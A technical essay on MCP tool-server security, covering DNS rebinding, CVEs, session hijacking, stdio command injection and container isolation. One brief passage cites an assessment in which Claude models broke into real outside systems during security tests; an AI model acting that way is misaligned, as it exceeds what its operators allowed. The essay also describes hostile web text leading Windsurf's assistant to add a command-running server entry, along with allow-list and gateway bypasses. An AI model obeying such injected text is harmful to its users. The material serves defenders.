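Some developers respond by turning the check off. Glama's *MCP 1.23.x DNS Rebinding Protection Fix* reproduces a note from a tool server for Nextcloud, a file-sharing program, whose maintainers did this after the default changed. They give one sound reason, which is that the server requires a login in production that a rebound page can't supply. They also say that only other servers, not browsers, are meant to connect to it. That reason is weak by itself, because DNS rebinding uses a browser to reach servers that were never meant for browsers. The note also shows how to turn the protection back on with a list of the cluster's names, which would have been the better choice.

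According to the documentation, the check can be turned off behind a reverse proxy that already controls the `Host` header. Developers who build on the kit's lower-level parts have to turn it on themselves, because it is still off there for compatibility with older code.

### CVE-2026-11624: a check that allows everything

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases lets agents query databases, much as `query_database` does on the project server. It had no way to check the `Host` header until version 0.25.0, which added the `--allowed-hosts` option alongside the existing `--allowed-origins`. Rapid7 reports that, to avoid breaking existing installations, both options default to `*`, which allows every value. The server prints a warning at startup if either is still `*`.

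OSV's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.4, the same as the Inspector flaw. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-11624* lists only versions below 0.25.0 as affected. A scanner that compares version numbers will therefore report an updated server as safe, even if it still accepts every host. The operator has to set both options to be protected.

Google's choice avoided the kind of failure that led the Nextcloud server's maintainers to turn off their check. Still, the Python kit's strict default seems better, because an operator soon notices a server that refuses all its clients but can easily miss a startup warning in a container's log.

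According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026), the Toolbox's developers had also left a hardcoded CORS header allowing every site in the code for the older HTTP+SSE transport, and it applied regardless of the new options.

The security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh presented DNS rebinding as a widely overlooked weakness of MCP servers in *MCPwned*, a talk at a developer conference in April 2026. On GitHub, Leitschuh noted that the attack on the Toolbox worked, but no longer in Chrome (JLLeitschuh, 2026).

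### Permission prompts in browsers

Chrome now blocks that attack by requiring a public website to get the user's permission before contacting the user's own machine or local network. The rules are in WICG's *Local Network Access*, a draft specification edited by Google engineers. It divides addresses into public ones, local ones such as 192.168.0.1, and loopback ones such as 127.0.0.1. When a page from a public address tries to connect to a local or loopback address, the browser asks the user for permission.

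The browser checks the IP address of each new connection, so changing a DNS record doesn't bypass the rule. The draft also treats 0.0.0.0 as a loopback address, which closes the older loophole.

In the DNS rebinding example, the developer wouldn't see a prompt. Only secure pages, normally those loaded over HTTPS, can ask for permission, and MDN's *Local network access* explains that requests from other pages fail. The attacker's page has to use plain HTTP because the project server has no certificate for the attacker's domain name. A cross-site request from an HTTPS page does produce a prompt, and the user may allow it.

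| Browser | Ordinary requests | WebSockets (two-way connections) |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Permission required since version 142, October 2025 | Permission required since version 147, April 2026 |
| Firefox for desktop | Gradual rollout from version 151; on by default in 153, July 2026 | Added in the beta of version 154 |
| Firefox for Android | Planned as of July 2026 | No date announced as of July 2026 |
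| Safari | No restriction as of April 2026 | No restriction as of April 2026 |

In *Intent to Ship*, Thompson (2025) had planned the Chrome launch for version 141 but delayed it because a bug could break the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks on Android. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes the gradual rollout in Firefox, and CyberInsider reports that version 153 turned the protection on by default. The dates for WebSockets in Chrome and the status of Safari come from Visualware (2026), a company whose network tests are affected by the prompts.

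Chrome originally used one permission to control a website's access to both the local network and the user's own computer. Chao (2026) announced in *Intent to Ship* that this permission would be split in two, so a user can let a website find a printer without also giving it access to programs on the computer.

The prompts leave several gaps. In Chrome, they don't apply when the whole browser tab opens a local address, so a link could still send the kind of GET request that the old Inspector acted on. As of Thompson's announcement, Android apps that display web pages in the system's WebView had the permission automatically. Companies can also grant it to every website through their browser policies.

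A page from the local network may not cause a prompt either. The WICG draft gives the example of a malicious login page on a public Wi-Fi network that could look for vulnerable programs on the user's machine. It also notes that most addresses on a company's IPv6 network count as public, so a browser might let a website contact a tool server there without asking. An administrator can configure the browser to treat those addresses as local, but a server that checks `Host` and `Origin` itself is protected in every browser.

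## The retirement of the server-sent events transport

The browser attacks work against any HTTP server that skips the `Host` and `Origin` checks. MCP's first network transport, HTTP+SSE, had two more weak points. It split a server's traffic between two endpoints and used a session ID to connect them. The maintainers have since replaced it, and in July 2026 they removed sessions from its successor, mainly because servers with sessions were hard to run at scale.

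### How HTTP+SSE works

Server-sent events (SSE) are a web standard for replies that stay open. The client makes an ordinary GET request, and the server keeps the connection open and writes a short block of text, called an event, whenever it has something to send. Events only travel from the server to the client, so the client needs another way to send its own messages. HTTP+SSE uses a second endpoint for this. If the project server used this transport, a tool call would work like this:

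1. The client sends a GET request to `/sse`, and the server keeps the connection open.
2. The server's first event, named `endpoint`, gives the client an address for its messages. The address normally contains a session ID.
3. The client sends each message, such as the `query_database` call, as a POST request to that address.
4. The server uses the session ID to find the client's open stream and writes the reply there.

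The event in step 2 could look like this:

```text
event: endpoint
data: /message?sessionId=b71e09c2-5d1f-4c8e-9a37-2f60d4a1e853
```

The transport rules in Model Context Protocol (2024) require the two endpoints and the `endpoint` event but don't mention a session ID, so they don't cover how hard one should be to guess. Library developers added the ID because a server with several clients has to match each POST request to a stream. The rules recommend authentication and require the `Origin` check, but an early copy of the rules has neither, so some of the first developers may never have seen that advice.

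### nginx-ui: a login check on only one endpoint

nginx-ui is a web interface for managing the web server nginx. It includes an MCP server with 12 tools, seven of which can change or restart nginx. Pluto Security, which discovered CVE-2026-33032, found that only one of the two endpoints checked for a login:

| Endpoint | What it does | Checks the caller's IP address | Checks for a login |
|---|---|---|---|
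| `/mcp` | Opens the event stream | Yes | Yes |
| `/mcp_message` | Receives tool calls | Yes | No |

The address check didn't protect new installations, because their list of allowed addresses was empty and nginx-ui treated an empty list as allowing every address. An attacker could call `nginx_config_add`, which writes a configuration file and reloads nginx, to send a website's traffic through their own machine and collect passwords. Running the container as a non-root user or from a minimal image wouldn't have prevented this.

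Pluto Security's statement that the attack needs no credentials is only partly true. Its demonstration posts to `/mcp_message` with a session ID, and opening a session requires a secret. The Hacker News (2026) explains that attackers could get around this with another flaw, CVE-2026-27944, which exposed the keys to nginx-ui's backups in versions before 2.3.3. On version 2.3.3 itself, an attacker would have needed to get the secret or a session ID some other way. A log file might have contained the session ID, since it is part of the URL and web servers usually log URLs.

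The fix added the missing login check and a test that both endpoints refuse requests without credentials. It came out in version 2.3.4 on 15 March 2026, eleven days after Pluto Security reported the flaw. Rapid7 (2026) notes that the official record also lists 2.3.5 as vulnerable, and recommends 2.3.6 to be safe. SC Media reports that the security company Recorded Future found attackers already exploiting the flaw in March. Pluto Security found 2,689 copies of nginx-ui on the public internet, but didn't establish how many had the flaw.

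A developer can also forget the login check when a server has only one endpoint, but the mistake is easy to find because the first request without credentials succeeds. At `/mcp`, nginx-ui would have correctly rejected such a request, while the tools stayed open at the other address.

### oatpp-mcp: a session ID that comes back

oatpp-mcp adds MCP to Oat++, a framework for writing web applications in C++. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes how it used a session's address in memory as the session ID. Programs reuse memory after they free it, so a new session often got the ID of an old one. An attacker could exploit this in four steps:

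1. The attacker opens and closes many sessions and records their IDs.
2. A legitimate client connects, and the server gives it one of those IDs.
3. The attacker posts requests under the same ID.
4. The server carries them out and writes the replies to the legitimate client's stream.

The attacker doesn't see the replies, but can use them to mislead the other user's model. A client normally accepts a reply only if its number matches that of a pending request. Many clients number their requests by counting upwards, so the attacker can send requests with many low numbers until one matches. In JFrog's demonstration, a user asked a Claude client to find a Python package for image processing. The client showed the package the attacker had chosen and discarded the real answer.

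The attacker can only trigger replies that the server can give. On the project server, an attacker with a stolen session ID could call `read_file` on a different file, so the model reads the wrong text. The attacker could also delete rows through `query_database` if the database account allows it, even though the attacker never sees the reply.

JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 6.8 out of 10, lists no version as safe and offers no workaround. Programs that use oatpp-mcp only over stdio aren't affected. For servers in general, JFrog recommends session IDs with at least 128 random bits. It also says the protocol requires secure session IDs, but Model Context Protocol (2025) only recommends them, and only for the newer transport.

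An unpredictable session ID prevents attackers from hijacking a session by guessing its ID, but it doesn't stop a stranger from opening a new session. Checking credentials on every request stops both. If several people have accounts on the server, the server must also check that each session ID belongs to the person using it.

### One endpoint, and later no sessions

Streamable HTTP, introduced in March 2025, has a single endpoint, and the server answers each POST request on the same connection, so it no longer needs a session ID to find the right stream. The server could still issue one to remember a client between requests, and *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) describes this as the developer's choice. The ID moved from the URL to the `Mcp-Session-Id` header, where it is less likely to end up in a log.

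The move from HTTP+SSE to Streamable HTTP made a stolen session ID more useful in one respect. Under HTTP+SSE, the server sent its reply to the victim's stream, but under Streamable HTTP it replies to whoever sent the request. If a server accepted a session ID in place of credentials, a thief could now read a customer table as well as change it.

The revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions, the opening handshake and the separate GET stream from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

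| | HTTP+SSE, November 2024 | Streamable HTTP, March 2025 | Streamable HTTP, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | Two | One | One |
| Request types | GET for the stream, POST for messages | POST, with optional GET and DELETE | POST only |
| Where the reply arrives | On the separate stream | In the response to the POST request | In the response to the POST request |
| Session ID | Normally in the URL | Optional, in a header | None |
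| After a lost connection | No rule for resuming | The server may let the client resume | The client sends the request again |

The Model Context Protocol maintainers give practical reasons for removing sessions. A company that ran several copies of a server had to send each client back to the copy that held its session, or have all the copies share a session store. Now any copy can answer any request. This also makes it easier to replace a container with a patched one, because clients have no session to lose.

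If the connection breaks during a call, the client has to repeat the request under a new number, and the server may already have finished the first one. If the project server's database account had write access, a statement that adds a row might run twice.

### State that the client carries

Some servers still have to keep state between calls. The maintainers suggest that a tool return an identifier, such as a `basket_id` for a shopping basket, which the model passes back in later calls. They see it as an advantage that the model can read this identifier and use it with other tools.

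But such an identifier can cause the same problem as a session ID. If a server gives a basket to anyone who knows its number, an attacker can guess the number or find it in a leaked conversation, so the server has to check that the basket belongs to the caller. Removing sessions created a similar problem for long-running jobs, which MCP calls tasks. The maintainers dropped the method for listing tasks because a server can't safely limit the list to one client's tasks without sessions.

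Servers can also have the client hold their state between calls. When a tool needs the user's confirmation, the server replies with a question and a value called `requestState`, and the client repeats the call with the answer and that value. In the maintainers' example, the user has to confirm the deletion of three files, and `requestState` is the list of those files in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. A client could change the list before sending it back, so a server that used such a value would have to sign it or recheck the caller's rights to each file.

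### Streamable HTTP still uses server-sent events

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has retired its two-endpoint transport but still uses server-sent events (SSE), although people often say it has retired SSE. Under the current rules, a server can answer a POST request with one JSON object or with a stream of server-sent events. The stream lets the server report progress before it sends the result, for example during a slow database query. A client that wants to hear when the server's list of tools changes sends a `subscriptions/listen` request, and the server replies with an event stream that stays open. Slides from MCP Dev Summit (2026) address the same confusion and distinguish the transports by their number of endpoints.

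An operator therefore can't identify the old transport by searching for `text/event-stream`, the content type of server-sent events, because both transports use it. The path isn't reliable either, since nginx-ui served its old event stream at `/mcp`, the usual path for the new transport. A better test is to open the stream and look at the first event:

```bash
curl -iN -H 'Accept: text/event-stream' http://127.0.0.1:8000/sse
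```

If the reply contains `event: endpoint`, the server still offers HTTP+SSE. The operator should repeat the test at `/mcp`, with credentials if the server requires them. A server that supports only the July 2026 revision should reject a GET request there with error 405.

### How long the old transport will last

The Model Context Protocol release post of July 2026 gives users of HTTP+SSE a year to move, but the formal deadline is shorter. The protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows the maintainers to remove the transport three months after their new deprecation policy becomes final. The policy normally requires at least twelve months, but HTTP+SSE is an exception because it had already been listed as deprecated in the specification for more than a year. If the policy was final when the revision came out, removal has been possible since the end of October 2026 at the latest.

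Removal happens only if the maintainers decide on it when they prepare a new revision, and it wouldn't switch off any servers. The official software kits have to mark the old transport as deprecated in their code, but they can keep it for as long as they support an older revision.

The Model Context Protocol specification advises developers who still have older clients to keep both old endpoints next to the new one during the move. A login check could then be missing from any of three endpoints. Clients that support both transports try the new one first and fall back to the old one if it fails, so users may not notice which one they are using. The operator should remove the old endpoints once the last old client is gone, especially as scanners already look for `/sse`.

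### SSE servers in the registry census

Kraishan's census of the official registry also compared servers by transport. The shares below are for servers with at least one finding that Kraishan rates as high severity:

| Transport in the registry entry | Share with a high-severity finding |
|---|---|
| SSE | 44.2% (136 of 308) |
| Streamable HTTP | 12.3% |
| No remote endpoint | 9.3% |

The difference is too large to be chance, but these are the scanner's raw results, not corrected for false alarms. If about 71% of the SSE findings are real, as with network exposures across the census, the true share is closer to 31%. That share would still be much higher than those of the other groups, which would also fall after correction.

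Kraishan takes SSE as a sign of older, less maintained code. The link to older code is plausible. The oldest registry entries date from September 2025, six months after Streamable HTTP replaced HTTP+SSE, so every SSE server listed there used a transport that was already out of date. Older repositories also had more findings across the census. The evidence on maintenance is weaker, because servers with recent updates did no better than the others.

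The census doesn't show that SSE caused the weaknesses. The lines the scanner flagged are just as dangerous with Streamable HTTP, and they may have come from the same early templates as the old transport. Kraishan's statistical model accounts for a project's age and size but doesn't include its transport, so it can't separate these explanations.

The scanner also wasn't designed to find the flaws that HTTP+SSE does make easier. It had no category for predictable session IDs, and it didn't analyze Go or C++, the languages of nginx-ui and oatpp-mcp. If a developer moves a server to Streamable HTTP and copies the old settings, the server will probably have the same findings. SSE servers account for only 136 of the 1,599 servers with a high-severity finding, so fixing all of them would still leave more than 90% of those servers with one.

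### Authentication is still optional

The July 2026 revision tightened the rules for servers that use OAuth. For example, a client now has to check which login service a response came from, if the response names one. But authentication is still only recommended, so a project server that answers unauthenticated requests can follow every mandatory transport rule.

### Headers that have to match the message

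Every request over Streamable HTTP must now repeat its method in the `Mcp-Method` header. For a tool call, the `Mcp-Name` header repeats the tool's name. A gateway, a program that filters traffic before it reaches the server, can use these headers to decide which calls to let through without reading the message itself.

Suppose the developer puts a gateway in front of the project server and lets contractors call only `read_file`. A contractor could try this request, shown here without the client details in the body:

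```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: read_file
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 9, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "query_database",
            "arguments": {"sql": "SELECT * FROM customers"}}}
```

The gateway reads the header and allows the call, but the body contains a request for the customer table. The specification requires the server to compare the header with the body and reject a mismatch with HTTP error 400 and the code `-32020`. A server written for an older revision lacks this check and may run the request in the body.

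The specification therefore advises gateways to reject requests whose `MCP-Protocol-Version` header is missing or names an older revision. This check isn't enough by itself, because the caller writes this header too and can claim any version. The operator should send a mismatched request like the one above through the gateway and make sure the server rejects it.

A caller can also bypass a gateway that blocks tools by name if the gateway doesn't decode Base64. Names with unusual characters are sent in Base64, and a caller can encode an ordinary name in the same way. `query_database` then becomes `=?base64?cXVlcnlfZGF0YWJhc2U=?=`, which a simple text comparison won't recognise. The specification requires gateways to decode such values before inspecting them. A list of permitted tools is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a gateway that fails to decode a name will then refuse the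 call.

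## Local standard input and the 2026 dispute over command execution

A server that uses stdio doesn't communicate over HTTP, so it has no headers to check, and it has no port for a stranger to connect to. Its weak point is the command that starts it. In April 2026, OX Security reported in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that many applications let outsiders choose this command, and blamed the design of MCP. Anthropic had already told OX Security that this was expected behaviour.

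### How stdio keeps strangers out

If the developer runs the project server directly on a laptop, a stdio session goes like this:

1. The client runs `python server.py` as its child process and holds the other end of its input and output.
2. It writes the `query_database` request as a line of text to the server's standard input.
3. The server writes the customer names as a line to its standard output. Log messages go to a third stream, standard error, because the Model Context Protocol rules allow only MCP messages on standard output.
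4. When the developer closes the assistant, the client closes the server's input and waits for it to exit. If the server keeps running, the client ends it by force.

Neither an internet scan nor DNS rebinding can reach a server that communicates over standard input and output (stdio). The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends stdio for local servers because it limits access to just the client.

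A web page can still reach stdio through another program that listens on a port, as happened with the MCP Inspector's proxy. The same guidance warns about all such proxies, because a script that steals the proxy's token can make it start any command.

### What the server can reach without a container

In this example, the project server has the developer's access to the laptop, including SSH keys and perhaps environment variables that hold cloud passwords. Some client libraries limit which variables the server gets, though this doesn't protect passwords stored in files. ExMCP, a library for the programming language Elixir, passes on only a short list of variables by default, plus any that the developer names.

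Many users also let the start command download the server. The first example in Docker's *Securing Model Context Protocol* (2025) runs `npx -y @org/mcp-server`, which downloads a package and starts it without asking for confirmation. The command doesn't specify a version, so a malicious new release can reach the developer's laptop without the developer choosing to install it.

MCP's maintainers don't promise that the stdio transport provides any protection. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation's summary of their security policy, the transport "is not a sandbox". A malicious server can already run code because the user started it, and a malicious client already controls the server it started. If one only crashes the other, the maintainers treat the crash as an ordinary bug.

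### What OX Security found

The researchers started with GPT Researcher, a program that uses AI agents to write research reports. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, it let users add their own stdio server by entering a command and its arguments. Any command they entered ran on the machine that hosted the program. The researchers traced this to MCP's official software kits, where a developer describes a stdio server like this:

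```python
StdioServerParameters(command="touch", args=["/tmp/test"])
```

`touch` is a standard Linux program that creates an empty file. When the client connects with these parameters, it starts `touch`, waits for an MCP reply and reports an error because none comes, but by then the file exists. An attacker would replace `touch` with a command that steals passwords or installs malware.

The kit has to run a program to check whether it is an MCP server, so the error comes too late. This is harmless if the developer wrote the command, but serious if it came from a form on a public website.

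OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists several ways for an outsider to supply the command. The simplest is a settings page without a login, as in the agent program Agent Zero. Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications, required a login, but anyone could register.

Letta AI, a service for building agents, offered only network transports on its settings page, but its servers still accepted stdio. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes how researchers intercepted the page's "Test connection" request, changed the transport to stdio and added a command, which ran on Letta's production servers.

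**Lists of allowed commands.** Flowise, a tool for building agents, accepted only certain programs and removed special characters. It allowed `npx`, whose `-c` option runs whatever command follows it. The researchers used `npx -c "touch /tmp/pwn"` to run `touch`, which Flowise would otherwise have blocked.

The coding tool Windsurf let its AI assistant edit the file that lists the user's MCP servers. Hostile text on a web page could lead the assistant to add an entry, and Windsurf then ran the command in that entry without asking the user. Cursor, Claude Code and other assistants required the user to approve the edit first, although some approval screens did not make clear what the edit would do.

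The researchers ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers. They also submitted a harmless test package to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it.

### Where the figure of 200,000 servers comes from

OX Security estimates that up to 200,000 servers are at risk. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* says 7,374 were found through Shodan, and VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains that the larger figure was extrapolated from about 7,000.

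Shodan can't find stdio servers, so the 7,374 are presumably applications with a web interface that can also start stdio servers. Whether a stranger can give one of these applications a command depends on its login settings and version, and the six live platforms are too few to show whether thousands of others would accept one. The count excludes the project server on the developer's laptop, since only the developer's own client connects to it.

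The 150 million downloads are an even weaker measure of exposure. flyingpenguin lists 73 million for the official Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a library for writing servers. These total 152 million. If OX Security added them up, it counted some installations twice, because installing FastMCP also installs the Python kit.

### Anthropic's reply

OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic answered that starting a command is an explicit part of how stdio works, and called the design "a secure default", according to flyingpenguin's quotations from the full report. Nine days after the first contact, Anthropic revised its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters, but didn't change the code. LangChain and FastMCP, whose libraries pass start commands to the official kit, also declined to treat this as a flaw in their libraries.

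In another part of its reply, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic says the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". This is a reasonable answer for a desktop assistant that asks before it edits a configuration file, but it doesn't apply to Agent Zero or Letta AI, where the attacker supplied the command and nobody else had to approve anything. Anthropic may have addressed the web applications separately. The published quotations come from OX Security, and Anthropic did not respond to VentureBeat's request for comment.

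OX Security had proposed changes to the kits, including a list of permitted commands. Its own work on Flowise shows why such a list would be weak. A list that permits `python` also permits `python -c`, which runs any Python code, and a list that permits `docker` lets an attacker start a container with the host's whole disk mounted. A list of complete commands with fixed arguments works, but every application needs a different one, and its developer can already write it without any change to MCP.

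Another proposal was a setting named `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, which developers would have to turn on before using commands that come from users. The setting would make the dangerous line easy to find in a code review, and some developers would probably notice the problem while typing the name, but it wouldn't stop an attack on an application whose developer had turned it on. Anthropic could have added it with little work.

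### Which setups the finding covers

Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, objects that many developer tools run commands from configuration files. Jupyter, a program for interactive coding, has used a nearly identical file format for about ten years. Hirschberg accepts that the applications had real flaws, but thinks each tool should be judged by how well it checks with the user before running a command. MCP in Claude Desktop and Cursor ranks in the middle of that comparison, because the user has to approve each server and restart the client.

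Smimite reaches a similar conclusion in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* after checking a tool server for compliance software. Smimite found that the attack couldn't apply to this server because it never starts other servers. The flaw is in applications that start servers from untrusted settings.

That seems right. Someone who can already run commands on a machine gains nothing by putting one in a configuration file there, so the source of the command decides whether there is a vulnerability:

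| Who supplies the start command | Does that person gain access? |
|---|---|
| The developer, in a file on their own laptop | No, the developer can already run any command there |
| A stranger, through a web application | Yes, to the machine that runs the application |
| A registered user of a shared web application | Yes, unless the operator meant users to run commands on that machine |
| The author of a shared project or a one-click installation link | Yes, if the user approves the command without understanding it |
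| The author of a web page that an AI assistant reads | Yes, if the assistant can add the server without approval, or the user approves it without understanding it |

For one-click installation, the Model Context Protocol guidance now requires clients to show the complete command, warn that it runs code on the user's system, and wait for explicit approval. The guidance recommends, but does not require, running the command in a sandbox. Hirschberg suggests adding a check like the one in direnv, which stores a hash of the approved file and requests approval again if the file changes. This would help guard against later edits by an assistant, provided the assistant can't approve them itself.

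Attackers have since targeted web applications that accept start commands. Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway and thinks the attackers probably entered through its internet-facing part. One likely route is a function for testing stdio servers, which ran the command it received. The function required a login, but attackers could bypass this through a flaw in how the web framework Starlette checked the `Host` header. Such a gateway can hold keys for AI services and the address and password of its database.

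Some vendors rejected OX Security's reports because their products run the commands inside a container or another sandbox. OX Security agrees that this can keep an attacker away from other users' data, but says the attacker can still mine cryptocurrency at the vendor's expense or use the machine to hide the origin of other attacks.

### Starting a stdio server in a container

A developer can keep the advantages of stdio and still restrict the server by making `docker` the start command. This is the client's configuration for the project server:

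```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "project-server": {
      "command": "docker",
      "args": [
        "run", "-i", "--rm", "--init",
        "--user", "10001:10001",
        "--mount", "type=bind,src=/home/dev/project,dst=/project,readonly",
        "--env", "DB_PASSWORD",
        "project-server"
      ],
      "env": { "DB_PASSWORD": "the-password" }
    }
  }
}
```

The `-i` flag keeps the server's input open; without it, the server would reach the end of its input and exit. Docker publishes no port, and the server can access the project folder but not the developer's SSH keys. The other hardening options from the corrected project server go in the same list, before the image name.

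`--init` helps the server shut down by running a small helper program as process 1 in the container. If a server doesn't exit when its input closes, the client normally sends it a termination signal, but Linux ignores that signal for process 1 unless the program handles it. The helper passes the signal on to Python. Without it, the client may kill only the `docker` command and leave the container running with the database password inside. Running `docker ps` after closing the assistant shows any containers left behind.

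The order of the arguments matters. The container example in Docker's 2025 post amounts to this command:

```bash
docker run -i --rm org/mcpserver:latest --user me
```

Docker reads options only up to the image name and passes everything after it to the container. `--user me` therefore goes to the server, perhaps as an account name, and doesn't set the container's user. Docker probably intended this, because its earlier `npx` example gives the server the same argument. But a reader could easily mistake it for a security setting while the server runs as root. If the image has no fixed start program (an `ENTRYPOINT`), the arguments after the image name also replace its default command. With the project server's image, Docker would look for a program called `--user` and fail.

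Docker's example would also start the server without its API key. The example puts the key under `env`, which sets the variable for the `docker` command on the laptop, but Docker doesn't copy that variable into the container without an option such as `--env SECRET_API_KEY`. In the configuration above, `--env DB_PASSWORD` copies the password into the container, but the password is still in the file as plain text, where any program running as the developer can read it.

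An attacker who can edit this file can still remove the restrictions or replace the whole command.

### Outbound connections

A container without a published port can still open connections to the internet, so a malicious package in the project server could upload the customer table.

The simplest protection is `--network none`, which leaves the container with only its own loopback interface. Stdio still works because its messages go through Docker rather than the container's network. An HTTP server can't normally use this setting, since its clients have to reach it over a network.

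`read_file` would work under this setting, but `query_database` wouldn't. The developer could split the project server into two containers, one with the project folder but no network and the other with access to the database but not the folder. An attacker who took over the first container couldn't get the database password. The agent can still pass text between the two, so a malicious line in `outage.md` could lead to an unwanted query.

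The database container needs a network that leads only to the database. On a Linux machine with Docker Engine, the developer can create a separate network and add a rule to the `DOCKER-USER` chain:

```bash
docker network create --subnet 172.30.0.0/24 db-only
iptables -I DOCKER-USER -s 172.30.0.0/24 ! -d 192.0.2.50 -j DROP
```

With `--network db-only`, the container can connect to the database at 192.0.2.50, and the rule drops packets the container sends to other machines. The rule doesn't cover connections to the host machine, which pass through a different chain. Docker may also forward the container's name lookups from the host machine, and an attacker can hide small amounts of data in the names.

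Operators should test a restriction like this before relying on it. Anthropic (September 2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the internet. This command tries to open a website from the restricted network and should end in an error:

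```bash
docker run --rm --network db-only project-server \
  python -c "import urllib.request as u; u.urlopen('https://example.com', timeout=5)"
```

### Allow-lists in ToolHive

ToolHive, a program from the company Stacklok, runs tool servers in containers and sends their web traffic through a proxy that checks each destination. In Stacklok's *Who are your MCP servers talking to?*, the list of permitted destinations for a GitHub server contains `.github.com` and `.githubusercontent.com` on port 443. A profile called `none` blocks all network access.

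An allow-list of domains reduces the damage from a malicious server and from server-side request forgery, but it doesn't separate legitimate uploads from theft when both go to a permitted domain. For example, an attacker who controls the GitHub server could put stolen files in their own GitHub repository.

According to Stacklok's *Network isolation*, ToolHive isolates every server by default. It uses the operator's list of allowed connections or, if the operator hasn't supplied one, the list from its own registry. Without either list, it permits web connections to any address. A developer's own server usually has neither, so it can upload data anywhere unless the developer writes a list.

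Even then, ToolHive blocks connections to the host machine. According to a March 2026 change note reproduced by the code-testing service Coveralls (2026), a container can otherwise reach services on the host through names such as `host.docker.internal` or the address 172.17.0.1. ToolHive's older setting for unrestricted internet access also allowed these connections, although users who turned it on probably wanted only the internet.

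### Docker's MCP Gateway

Docker's tool for this is the MCP Gateway, a program that sits between the AI application and its tool servers. The client connects only to the gateway. According to Docker's *MCP Gateway*, when the client calls a tool, the gateway finds the right server and starts it in a container if it isn't running. The gateway then supplies any passwords the server needs, applies the restrictions and passes on the call.

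The Docker reference for the gateway's command gives these options:

| Option | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `--cpus` and `--memory` | 1 processor, 2 GB | Limits how much of the machine each server can use |
| `--block-secrets` | On | Blocks calls and replies that contain what looks like a password or key |
| `--log-calls` | On | Records tool calls |
| `--block-network` | No default given, so apparently off | Blocks connections to forbidden destinations |
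| `--verify-signatures` | No default given, so apparently off | Checks the signature of a server's image |

An operator who wants network limits should therefore ask for them explicitly. The scan for secrets is no substitute, because the gateway checks only the messages between client and server. If the project server opens its own connection to an attacker's machine, the gateway doesn't check that traffic. The scan would also miss a customer table sent through the gateway, because the table contains nothing that looks like a key.

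The gateway uses stdio by default but can also listen on a port, where it can require a token to protect against DNS rebinding. A client's configuration doesn't always show which transport is in use. The last example in Docker's 2025 post starts `socat`, which copies the messages to port 8811 on the host machine, but someone checking only the client's file would see what looks like an ordinary stdio server and conclude that no port is open.

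The gateway needs permission to start containers, and an example in the Docker documentation grants it by mounting the Docker socket into the gateway's container. In an ordinary installation, an attacker who took over the gateway would then control the host machine, no matter how tightly the gateway restricts the servers behind it.

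## Apache Pinot and Langflow: what container hardening can and cannot limit

A container can restrict which machines the project server connects to, but the server still has to log in to its database, and anyone who can use the server can also use that login. In one 2026 case, strangers could call the tools of the MCP server for Apache Pinot, a database, and the server queried Pinot for them. In another, strangers could run their own code inside the server process of Langflow, a program for building AI agents. Closing the port would have kept strangers on the network out of both. The other container settings would have limited the damage in Langflow but made no difference in the Pinot case.

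### Akamai's review of about 300 servers

The internet security company Akamai used an automated, AI-supported tool to review about 300 official MCP servers. It examined how each server checks its callers and what rights the server has on the system behind it, both of which MCP leaves to the developer. Akamai describes flaws in three servers:

| Server | What was missing | What an attacker could do | Response |
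|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Pinot, CVE-2026-49257 | A login check, unless the operator turned one on | Call every tool | Fixed in version 3.1.0, May 2026 |
| Apache Doris, CVE-2025-66335 | A check on one argument of the query tool | Run any SQL statement, after getting access to a connected client | Patched in December 2025 |
| Alibaba RDS, CVE-2026-9680 | A login check on a search tool | Read stored table names and structures | Alibaba declined to fix it |

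Akamai describes the three as examples of a broader problem and doesn't give a total, so we can't conclude that only 1% of the servers had a problem.

The Doris server had the most elaborate defences of the three. It verified each user's token, assigned the user a clearance level from "public" to "secret", and checked each query before running it. But the query tool also accepted a database name, which the server put in front of the query without checking it. An attacker could add a semicolon and a second statement to that name. The query check did not catch this because it examined only the first part of the combined text.

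Alibaba classified Akamai's report as "not applicable". Anyone who uses that server has to protect it themselves, because it listens on 0.0.0.0 and all versions have the flaw.

### What a stranger could ask Pinot to do

Companies use Pinot to analyse data that changes constantly, such as records of what users click on. The company StarTree publishes the MCP server for it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-49257* (2026), the server listened on 0.0.0.0 port 8080 by default, with authentication off. A query from a stranger worked like this:

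1. The stranger sends a `tools/call` request to port 8080 without any credentials.
2. The server checks that the query begins with `SELECT`. It doesn't check which tables the query reads.
3. The server sends the query to Pinot with its own token or password.
4. Pinot sees a valid account and returns the rows, which the server passes on to the stranger.

Security people call a server in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own rights for someone who has none. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49257* reports 14 tools that strangers could call, including some that create schemas and change table configurations.

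Akamai says the flaw could allow a full takeover of the database, but that depends on the account the operator gave the server. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-49257* notes that strangers could change schemas only where the server's account had permission to. With a read-only account, they could have read every table that account could access but changed nothing.

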